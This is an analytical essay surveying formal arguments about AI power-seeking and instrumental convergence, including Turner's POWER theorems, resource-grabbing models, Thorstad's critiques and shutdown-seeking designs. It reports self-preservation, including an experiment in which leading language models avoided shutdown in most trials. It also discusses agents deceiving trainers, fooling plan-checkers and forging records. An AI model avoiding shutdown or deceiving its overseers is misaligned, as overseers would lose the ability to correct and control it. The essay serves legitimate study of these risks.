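The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the agent's patience. If γ is 0.5, a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares almost entirely about its long-run average reward. The agent is a maximiser in the strict sense because it always follows the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

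Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write as POWER, takes a range of possible reward functions and averages how well the agent could do under each of them from a given state:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V(s) − r(s) ].

Here V(s) is the highest total the agent could expect from state s onwards. Subtracting r(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

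Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two numbers. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4. If a patient agent can stay in the first of two states but must return to it after each visit to the second, its POWER is 7/12, because it can spend at most half its time in the second state.

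POWER takes the whole future into account, whereas empowerment depends on how many steps the observer looks ahead. In some worlds, empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

POWER still depends on which reward functions the observer considers. If the only one rewards shutdown and nothing else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for claims that hold no matter which reward functions the observer starts with.

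### What "most" means

A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to the states in a different order. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour option X over option Y if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour X as strictly favour Y.

Suppose a very patient agent must choose between two doors. Door A leads to a single final state, *a*. Door B leads to a hall, from which the agent can go on to *b*, *c* or *d*. The agent stays for ever in whichever final state it reaches. Each final state has a different reward, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 24 possible assignments. Because the agent will spend for ever in its final state, it ignores any reward on the way and takes the door that leads to the 4. It therefore takes door A in 6 of the assignments and door B in the other 18.

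We can get the same ratio without listing the assignments. All six assignments that favour door A put the 4 at *a*. Swapping the rewards of *a* and *b* moves the 4 to *b*, and similar swaps move it to *c* or *d*. Each of these six assignments therefore has three partners that favour B, and no two of the six share a partner.

Turner and colleagues' definition guarantees only that B's count is at least as high as A's. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that when there are *n* such swaps, B's count is at least *n* times A's. Their result also covers some agents that don't optimise.

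The agent's choice in this example depends on its patience. Suppose the hall has a reward of 0, *a* has 3 and the best state behind door B has 4. An agent that takes door A earns 3 at every step, while one that takes door B earns nothing at the first step and up to 4 at each step after that. Door B is better only if 4γ is greater than 3, so an agent with γ below 0.75 takes door A. An agent with no patience (γ = 0) compares only the rewards of *a* and the hall.

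### The two theorems

One of Turner and colleagues' theorems holds however patient the agent is. Suppose two actions, X and Y, lead into separate parts of the world, and everything the agent could do after Y has a relabelled counterpart among the things it could do after X. Then X is optimal at least as often as Y for most reward functions, and it usually leads to at least as much POWER. Tarsney's permuted rankings rely on the same kind of relabelling.

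This condition is hard to meet because the counterparts have to match step for step. The example with two doors doesn't meet it, since the agent reaches *a* in one step but *b*, *c* or *d* in two. It would if the agent could also stay in the hall forever, because the hall would then be a counterpart of *a*.

The other theorem covers fully patient agents, for which only the long run counts. It compares the final states, or repeating cycles of states, in which an agent can end up. If one set of these outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. This theorem does apply to the doors.

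A patient agent with several states to choose from will therefore usually not stay in any particular one for ever. A robot may still pass through the middle of a room, even though it is unlikely to stop there for good. But it cannot pass through shutdown, because no action leads out of it, so under most reward functions the agent avoids shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost is just to the left, going left ends the game at once, while going right keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

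An optimal agent doesn't always choose more POWER. In one small world that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to only 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with a probability of 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent could do across different goals, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. Similarly, an airport may have flights to three cities while the railway station has trains to only two of them. If the trains arrive sooner, everyone whose favourite city is one of those two should go to the station.

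The theorems are about options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real-world agents seldom see the whole state of their surroundings, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Resources that pay for themselves

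Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the world into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each of them. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology or the means to travel to a new region. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state the region could be in.

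The model's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. For example, solar panels take energy to build but eventually generate more than that. A "free lunch" requires no resources from the agent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about an agent that could have a cheap lunch in some region.

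- If the agent is indifferent to the region and has resources to spare for the cheap lunch, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there.
- If the extra resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, *every* best plan takes resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to it, every best plan still takes resources from there when the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

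To prove the second result, let u be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions using only those regions' own resources. A plan that takes nothing from the region achieves at most u elsewhere, and a plan that uses the region's resources achieves more. Since the agent is indifferent to the region itself, leaving it alone brings no benefit that could make up the difference.

The "Bit Universe" example illustrates the results. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others.

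Suppose the agent's home region is 0000, another region is 1011, and the agent cares only about home. Using only its own bits, it would have to burn two to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four bits in the other region instead, it can turn its whole home region into 1s, so every best plan does this.

Suppose the agent also cares about the other region. If a 1 there is worth 1 and a 1 at home is worth 3, it still burns the whole region, because it gains at least 2 from every exchange. If the values are swapped, it burns a bit at home and turns the other region into 1111. Inhabitants who liked their region as 1011 lose in both cases.

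These results depend on several assumptions. The agent must be a perfect maximiser that knows the outcome of every action it could take. The regions must affect one another only through resources. If burning one region's forests spoiled the air in another, for example, the model would not apply. The agent must gain more resources by taking them than it uses up in the process, including any it uses to overcome resistance. For the second and third results, the resources must also make a better outcome possible elsewhere.

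Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a sufficiently powerful AI would meet the last two conditions on Earth. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly ten times as much energy in living matter. Space contains far more energy, but that would not give the agent a reason to leave Earth's alone, because it could take both. It would trade with humans only as long as trade brought in more resources than force would.

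The model specifies precisely when an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about. It is weaker as evidence for instrumental convergence, because its results assume that the resources are useful and worth what the agent uses up to get them. The results hold for every utility function that meets these conditions, but they don't establish how many do.

### From useful to catastrophic

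Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but argues that it doesn't show that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. The argument for that conclusion depends on the strongest of the three claims he distinguishes, that many agents will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues' theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They might help to show that an agent with catastrophic aims would resist shutdown, but not that agents are likely to have such aims.

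The link to POWER doesn't close this gap either, because POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it has. Thorstad points out that the theorems are compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. They are also compatible with an agent that values shutdown most and therefore shuts itself down.

Thorstad's earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) gives a longer version of the argument that also covers Benson-Tilsen and Soares. It is plausible but hardly new that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans every morning with little concern for their welfare. The interesting case is an agent that does care about humans, where the result depends on how much it cares and how much it could gain elsewhere. In the Bit Universe,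 the designers presumably choose the value of each region. If they gave the human region a high value, the agent would move resources into it.

Thorstad adds that moving resources from one place to another is often harmless or even right, and that philosophers have studied many ways to rule out extreme sacrifices. A designer could make the agent risk-averse, cap its utility, or give it firm rules about what it may not do, even to achieve a good result.

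The designers would have to get the agent to value the right things about the human region, not just to value the region highly. In the Bit Universe, the agent turns a highly valued region into 1111 even if the inhabitants prefer 1011. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that agents will value the right things by default, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad replies that current systems already reproduce many human moral judgements. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they take the agent's utility function as given.

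### A room full of harmless states

Thorstad next objects that the counting argument can be used against its own conclusion. Suppose designers add a region called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. All of Dreamland's states are harmless, such as different ways of counting sheep.

Suppose door C in the example with the doors leads to a Dreamland with 12 states, so that there are now 16 final states. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, a patient agent chooses door C with probability 12/16. The reasoning that suggested agents would avoid shutdown now suggests that most of them would choose Dreamland. Designers could raise this probability by adding more states to Dreamland.

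Thorstad sees a problem with both replies. If agents really would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the 12 states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the case for expecting agents to avoid shutdown also relied on counting states.

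| Door | Final states | Probability of being chosen if all 16 states are equally likely to be best | Probability if the agent values all 12 dream states alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| B | 3 | 3/16 | 3/5 |
| C (Dreamland) | 12 | 12/16 | 1/5 |

The last column counts Dreamland as a single state, so there are five possible best states and door B is the favourite again. This suggests a way to defend the counting argument. An agent that wants paperclips, hospitals or cathedrals will find none of them in any of Dreamland's states. The states outside Dreamland differ in ways that many agents might care about, so they should count separately.

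That defence is reasonable, but it makes the count depend on the observer's judgement of which differences an agent is likely to care about. Shutdown raises the same question, because the model represents it as one state even though the rest of the world carries on afterwards. An agent that wants hospitals may care a great deal about whether its successor builds them.

### How an agent comes by its goal

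Thorstad also argues that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its rewards, because the agent acts on the values it has. If it is unsure what its reward function is, its expected utility already accounts for that uncertainty, so it has no further reason to consider permutations. The number of permutations that favour keeping options open could still matter if a slightly different design or training could easily have produced an agent with permuted values. An agent that favoured shutdown would then be a lucky exception.

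Thorstad doubts that an agent could usually have ended up with permuted values so easily. Suppose someone meets an old lady who needs help to cross the street. They value helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to permute these values, 18 favour a crime. These are the same numbers as for doors A and B, but nobody would conclude that this person had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. The person's values were shaped by their upbringing and capacity to learn, not assigned at random, and the risk would not rise much if we thought of ten more crimes.

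Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They point out that by "most" they mean a count in which every permutation is weighted equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful ways of seeking power. But their model doesn't include how an agent acquires its goal, so it can't show how likely designers are to fail.

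### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add that process to the model. They consider agents trained with rewards. As Turner and Tadepalli note, such an agent will not necessarily aim for reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar assume only that the agent learns some goal that would make its behaviour in training optimal. They represent this goal as a reward function and call the set of all reward functions that meet this condition the training-compatible goal set.

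An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows why this set can contain unwanted goals. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states ahead of it occurred in training. Permuting the rewards of those states does not change what was optimal in training, so every permuted goal stays in the training-compatible set. This partly answers Thorstad's objection, because the same training could have produced any of the permuted goals.

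The proof uses a swap, as in the example with the doors. Let *x* be a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let N be the number of visits it can expect, with later visits discounted. The agent gets the shutdown state's reward only once, so if shutting down is optimal, that reward must be at least N times the reward of *x*. After we swap the two rewards, the agent can get N times the larger reward by returning to *x*, but only the smaller one by shutting down, so it avoids shutdown if N is greater than 1. If there are *n* states like *x*, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, that is at least three quarters.

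N can easily be large for a patient agent. If the agent reaches *x* on its second step and then stays there, N = γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.95, N is 19, so the agent would shut down only if it valued shutdown at least 19 times as much as *x*. This result assumes that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it receives a final state's reward at every later step. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If every state in which the agent carried on had a negative reward, shutting down could be its best option.

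Turning the count into a probability also requires assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random, with equal chances for all. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifications and would like others to relax it. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override, notes the same limit and says that the result still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns compatibility with training instead of optimality.

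Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that it is implausible to assume that all goals compatible with an agent's experience are equally likely. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended will probably leave it alone, even if they have never seen one before, because they have learned what theft is and that it is wrong, whichever animal is taken. If all goals compatible with their experience were equally likely, they would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to leave it. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well do so in an unfamiliar situation.

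The CoinRun agent gives some support to both sides. It learned the wrong goal, so training can leave important parts of an agent's goal undetermined. But running to the end of the level is a simple extension of what it did in training, and a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would seldom be that simple.

The probability of shutdown depends on whether training makes some goals more likely than others. Suppose there are three states like *x*, and training makes each goal that favours shutdown *w* times as likely as each of its three swapped partners. The agent shuts down with probability *w*/(*w* + 3), which is 25% if *w* is 1 and 90% if *w* is 27. With 999 such states, *w* would have to be about 9,000 to reach 90%. The number of states is therefore a serious obstacle to making shutdown likely if each additional state takes its own share of the probability. If the agent instead learns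 to treat whole kinds of situation alike, as Thorstad expects, adding more states of the same kind makes little difference.

Training might also make goals that favour seeking power more likely than they would be if every goal were equally likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an advanced system with unwanted goals would behave well in training as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the unwanted goals.

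*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that good behaviour is. Its approach allows for some connection between familiar and unfamiliar situations, which Krakovna and Kramar's model rules out.

Experiments with language models give some evidence about how training carries over. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took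 priority over any other reduced it to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told exactly how to comply.

These models are old, and shutdown in this test only interrupted a task they had been told to finish. Still, the number of states each choice led to was about the same whatever the instructions said, so a count of states can't explain why the wording made so much difference. A better explanation is how the models had learned to interpret and rank instructions.

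## Final goals that give little reason to acquire resources

Counting possible goals, as Turner and colleagues did, doesn't tell us which goals favour resources or how strongly. To find out, we can keep the agent a maximiser in the strict sense and change only what it wants. Let V(R) be the highest expected utility it can achieve with resources R. It acquires an extra amount E only if

V(R + E) − V(R) > c,

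where c is the expected utility it loses in getting them, for instance through delay or the risk of a fight. For most goals V never falls as R grows, because an agent can leave resources unused. How fast V rises depends on the goal.

### Open-ended goals

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible or calculating the decimals of π, can always achieve more of it. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and each clip takes a gram of steel. Another tonne of steel lets it make a million more clips, whether it is the agent's first tonne or its billionth. The agent therefore keeps acquiring steel as long as getting another tonne means giving up fewer than a million clips.

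Not every open-ended goal has this effect. If the agent's utility were the logarithm of the number of clips, going from one tonne of clips to two would be worth as much as going from a billion tonnes to two billion. The agent would always prefer more steel, but once it had a lot, an extra tonne would be worth almost nothing to it.

### Capped goals

Now suppose the agent wants just one paperclip, so its utility is 1 if at least one exists and 0 otherwise. With its present resources it has a 0.99 chance of success, and with more steel and a spare machine the chance would be 0.999. The extra resources would raise its expected utility by 0.009, so it acquires them only if the process of getting them would lower expected utility by less than that. Raising the chance again, to 0.9999, would add only 0.0009. Even unlimited resources could add at most 0.01 to its present expected utility.

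With the cap, the agent still has some reason to acquire more resources, so the direction of convergence is unchanged, but the degree is much lower. Thorstad treats claims about direction and degree as separate.

An agent is deterred only by losses it cares about. If it cares only about the clip, it has no reason to avoid stealing steel unless the theft puts the clip at risk. A 2% risk that the owner will come and destroy the clip is enough to deter it. Suppose it also values leaving other people's property alone, at 0.02. Then no theft is worthwhile, because the most it could gain is 0.01. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible would steal despite placing the same fixed value on leaving property alone, once enough clips were at stake. Thorstad makes a related point that staying in existence may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, because it may conflict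 with others, such as respecting people's wishes.

An agent that cares only about a capped goal may never stop pursuing it, like Bostrom's agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this "entrenchment" and give three conditions that produce it. The agent maximises expected utility, gives every possible event a probability above zero, and gets utility only from meeting or exceeding a target. If the target is a thousand paperclips, such an agent might make a million and be 99.999% sure of success, yet still have a reason to make more.

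Changing the target to *exactly* a thousand removes the reason to make extra clips, because they would spoil the result, but the agent still has a reason to keep counting. A deadline helps more, because nothing the agent does after the date can affect whether it met the target. An agent that is unsure of the date might still carry on.

### What it means to promote a goal

The agent that wants one paperclip would have little chance of making it with no resources. A moderate amount provides most of the benefit, and having more adds very little. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) bases a general objection to Bostrom on this kind of comparison.

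Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural reading of "promotes" is "makes more likely", but Sharadin asks what the comparison should be. It can't in general be doing nothing, because doing nothing can itself promote a goal. In Sharadin's example, Artie will get a job at Princeton only by not contacting the university again. Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only when compared with a particular alternative.

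Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none. Sharadin accepts this but finds it no cause for alarm, since agents will seldom have to choose between the two. We could make that choice rarer still by guaranteeing every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. Similarly, almost any goal would give a person reason to eat other people rather than eat poison, but this is little cause for worry if ordinary food is also available.

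Sharadin argues against the claim that almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, which would be alarming if true. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle class should avoid having the million.

The gum example is slightly too strong for a perfect maximiser. The shop might have run out, and a millionaire could send a driver to every other shop in town, so the extra money raises the chance of success a little, as the spare machine did for the paperclip. Sharadin's paper mostly sets aside how strong such reasons are, but suspects that they are usually very weak. If so, this undermines the claim that almost all agents will go to extremes, but not the claim that they have some reason to acquire more.

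Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. Counting one more grain of sand does this for an agent that wants to count every grain on a beach, while acquiring a fleet of trucks does not. This account makes convergence look very unlikely, but it struggles to explain how ordinary means promote goals. Buying a plane ticket to visit a sister doesn't make the world much more like one in which the traveller is with her. A maximiser values the ticket because it makes the visit more likely, so the comparison of probabilities is more relevant here.

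Bostrom mostly uses open-ended goals as examples, and Sharadin has two replies. The first is that nobody has shown that most goals of a superintelligence would be open-ended. The second, which resembles Gallow's remark about becoming a billionaire, is that *having* extreme resources may be useful when *pursuing* them is not. Suppose a paperclip maker can choose a plan with a 95% chance of securing 200 tonnes of steel, or gamble on getting 1,000 tonnes. If either plan fails, it gets nothing. The safer plan yields 190 tonnes on average, so the gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 19%.

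Sharadin's second reply weakens as the possible gain grows. If the gamble could yield 10 million tonnes, a chance of 0.002% would be enough. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its steel is therefore an exception to Sharadin's reassurance. How much this exception matters depends on how likely such agents are.

### Near-term goals

An agent may want as much as possible but want it soon. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a rule that applies both to when an animal should start to breed and to when a person should retire. The agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and collect it when the two rates become equal.

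An agent that discounts the next period by more than half will turn down a chance to double its resources by waiting one period, even if its goal is open-ended. Suppose it has 100 units of resources, can turn each into one unit of utility, and will have 200 units if it waits. If it values a unit of utility in the next period at 0.4 units now, waiting is worth 80, so it spends all 100 units now.

If d is 0.6 and the resources keep doubling, each period of waiting multiplies their value by 1.2, so the agent always does better by waiting and never spends anything. In practice, growth usually slows down. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a reward that grows by the same amount each period. With a discount rate of 5% per period, the best time to collect it is after 20 periods. An observer would see this agent accumulate for 20 periods, like the household saving for retirement, and then spend everything.

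How long a "near-term" agent accumulates resources depends on how fast they grow. Suppose an agent values tomorrow's utility at only 0.4 of today's, but can double its resources every hour. Waiting an hour lowers the value of each unit by about 4% but doubles the number of units, so the agent waits. A short horizon is therefore a much weaker safeguard against an agent that can gather resources quickly.

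An agent can discount the future without being impatient. If it has a 60% chance of losing everything before the next period, its d is also 0.4. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slow growth in rewards can look the same as steep discounting, so an observer who sees an agent spend at once can't tell from that alone whether it is impatient or has nothing good to invest in. The cause matters for what the agent does next. An agent that discounts because someone may switch it off has a reason to prevent this, but one that simply cares less about tomorrow doesn't.

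### Goals about the agent's own acts

Some goals depend on what an agent does and what happens along the way, not only on the state of the world at some later time. Wanting to play a piece of music from start to finish is one example. An agent that wants humans to *end up* in control could seize power now and give it back later, but the seizure itself would defeat the goal of an agent that wants humans to *remain* in control.

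One proposal uses this distinction to design a safer paperclip-making agent. The agent would rate each plan on whether it leads to many paperclips and whether humans remain in control throughout, and would choose a plan that does well on both. It would still buy steel, but it would give a low rating to a plan to seize the steelworks and lock out the owners.

The proposal doesn't explain how the agent would learn what "in control" means or apply that idea in unfamiliar situations. Critics also worry that if developers train the agent with a program that recognises acceptable plans, the agent will learn to fool that program. An agent that cares only about future paperclips will probably make more of them than one that also considers the second question, so competing developers may be tempted to leave that question out.

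A goal about acts may still give an agent reason to acquire resources. If an agent wants only to answer the present question truthfully, and already knows the answer, more money would not help it. But an agent that wants to make as many true statements as possible has an open-ended goal, so it would benefit from a long life and many computers. Even someone who only wants to keep their promises may have to save money to do so.

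Goals about whole histories, if drawn at random, can make an agent even more likely to prefer survival. Suppose an agent can shut down now or carry on for ten steps, with two choices at each. Carrying on leads to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and shutting down leads to one. If each history is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it prefers to shut down is 1 in 1,025. Caring about more than future states therefore makes an agent less acquisitive only if its preferences have the right content, such as a firm rule about what it does now.

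Records make the distinction less sharp. A goal about how the agent behaves all year could be restated as a goal about what its logbook contains on 31 December. The two goals lead to the same behaviour if nobody can alter the logbook, but if the agent can forge entries, the second goal gives it a reason to forge them instead of behaving as the first goal requires.

### Goals confined to one domain

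*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that even a chess robot, whose goal seems about as harmless as a goal can be, would have reason to get resources, avoid being turned off, resist changes to its goal, make copies of itself and improve its own algorithms. The paper gives the argument for each in a single conditional sentence.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, rejects the chess example. Programmers define the space of possibilities that a chess program searches, and the program's goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets the program search more chess positions, but the search still doesn't include acts such as robbing a bank. The post objects that supposing the program could search a wider space that includes such acts assumes what is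 in dispute. It adds that if we taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill people, it would not be surprising if the drone killed its opponent.

Both sides are largely right, because one is describing a robot that can act in the world and the other a program that can only make moves. The difference comes from the options each system has, not from its goal. Even a program with the goal of ruling the world could not pursue it if all it could do was make legal moves on a board.

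Limiting an agent's options is a safeguard only if the remaining options have limited effects. In one experiment, researchers evolved programs to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program made moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed. These moves were legal but had effects outside the game, and the program didn't need to understand why they worked. A fixed limit on the size of the board would have prevented this, but the researchers would have had to foresee the problem.

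In Bostrom's thought experiment about the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers, a machine built to settle the hypothesis turns the Earth into computing hardware to help with the calculation. Its goal is equally abstract, and whether the hypothesis is true doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. The machine takes the planet because Bostrom supposes that it can, that more computing power would help, and that it has no other goal. Wikipedia's article on instrumental convergence credits a similar scenario to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory.

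The goal is also capped, because the machine either settles the hypothesis or doesn't. Suppose it has a 1% chance of success with its present hardware and a 60% chance with the whole planet. Acquiring the planet then adds 0.59 of the utility of success, compared with 0.009 for the paperclip maker's extra resources. A cap restrains an agent only when the agent is already almost certain to succeed. For a hard problem, a capped goal can justify nearly as much acquisition as an open-ended one.

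### Goals that oppose power or favour shutdown

The remaining goals give an agent a direct reason not to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro calls such goals, including the goal of turning oneself off, "perverse" and considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

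A small difference in the goal can change whether an agent has a reason to seek power. An agent that wants to use few resources itself has a reason to live like the hermit, but if it wants the whole world to use few resources, it has a reason to gain power over everyone who uses them.

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its off button if it could reach it. To get useful work from it, the designers would put a barrier in the way. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and promise access in return for completing tasks. If the system learned to break codes, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so it would not go on to use this ability in other dangerous ways.

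Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down is also less prone to entrenchment. A paperclip maker can always doubt that its clips exist, but a system that is still thinking can be certain that it hasn't shut down. Once it succeeds, no agent remains to keep checking. It might still try to disempower humans first, for fear that a failed attempt would be its last chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people would probably try to stop it, so a straightforward attempt to shut down would be more reliable.

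Permanent shutdown is a safer goal than temporary shutdown. A system that wants to switch off temporarily, especially one that also has other goals, may build defences to protect itself while it is off. Training could also go wrong and produce a system that wants to shut down as many times as possible, an open-ended goal that would give it a reason to make sure someone keeps turning it back on.

A system whose final goal is to be shut down has almost no use for extra resources if it can easily reach its off button. Locking the button in a safe gives the system a reason to acquire them. Computing power could help it crack the code, and influence over people could help it persuade them to open the safe. It might also behave badly so that people switch it off, and critics add that great harm might achieve this more reliably than minor harm.

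Goldstein and Robinson accept that designers must make honest work the easiest route to shutdown. They suggest responding to bad behaviour by lowering the system's computing power until it can do very little, without switching it off. They also argue that a failed design tends to end with the system off, so designers can try again. They concede that a suitable barrier to shutdown may be impossible to build for a superintelligence. So the goal of being shut down gives a system little reason to acquire power when shutdown is easy, but the system then shuts down instead of working.

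Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems that show how hard it is to keep an agent from trying either to prevent or to cause its own shutdown. Under some fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen with its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Both will often do so even when it means giving up something they value, and more patient agents will give up more. Only an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes leaves the button alone, and a small improvement to either outcome would end that indifference.

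Thornley's suggested solution is an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however good either was. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the possible game lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

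Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If an agent can either collect one coin in a short game or press a button to extend the game and collect 100, an ordinary maximiser presses the button. The neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 50.5 coins on average, and its shortfall grows with the number of coins available in the longer game. Neutrality also removes only one reason to seek power, because within a life of any given length the agent still wants as many coins as it can get.

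The table gives the behaviour that each kind of goal predicts for a perfect maximiser, and the circumstances that would change the prediction.

| Final goal | Example | Predicted behaviour | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | As many paperclips as possible | Keeps acquiring while the gain exceeds the cost | Steeply diminishing returns, or a high risk of losing everything |
| Capped | One paperclip | Acquires enough to make success very likely, then only what is nearly free | A very hard task, or no concern for anything except certainty |
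| Near-term | As many paperclips as possible, with the next period discounted by 60% | Spends now, even if waiting would double its resources | Resources that grow much faster than the agent discounts |
| About its own acts | Answering the present question truthfully | Acquires only what the act requires | A goal of performing the act as often as possible |
| Confined to one domain | Winning at chess | Gathers advantages on the board if it can only make moves | The ability to recognise and take useful actions outside the game |
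| Averse to power | Using as few resources as possible itself | Gives resources away or leaves them alone | A goal that also covers what others use |
| In favour of shutdown | Being permanently switched off | Switches itself off at once | A barrier that resources or influence could overcome |

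## Decision rules that fall short of maximising

The agents in the last section all took their best option, whatever their goal, but few real agents do this. If the pursuit of power depended on strict maximising, the loose sense of "maximiser" would seldom fit a person, a company or an AI system. We can test this dependence by keeping the goal fixed and weakening the agent's decision rule, first to accepting any option that is good enough and finally to choosing at random.

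### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon doubted that anyone running a business is like this. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out an alternative in which the agent has to search for its options. It starts with an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option it should find, and takes the first option that reaches that level. Simon called this satisficing.

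A satisficer selling a house might decide to take the first offer of at least £300,000. A maximiser would have to estimate, at each offer, how likely a better one was and how much waiting would cost, but the satisficer needs neither estimate.

Simon added that aspiration levels rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. A satisficer can therefore keep accumulating for a long time. Suppose a company aims each year to earn 5% more than the year before, and stops looking for new business once it reaches that target. It never searches for the most profitable plan, but after 15 years it earns a little more than twice what it did at the start. Someone who saw only its accounts could easily take it for a maximiser.

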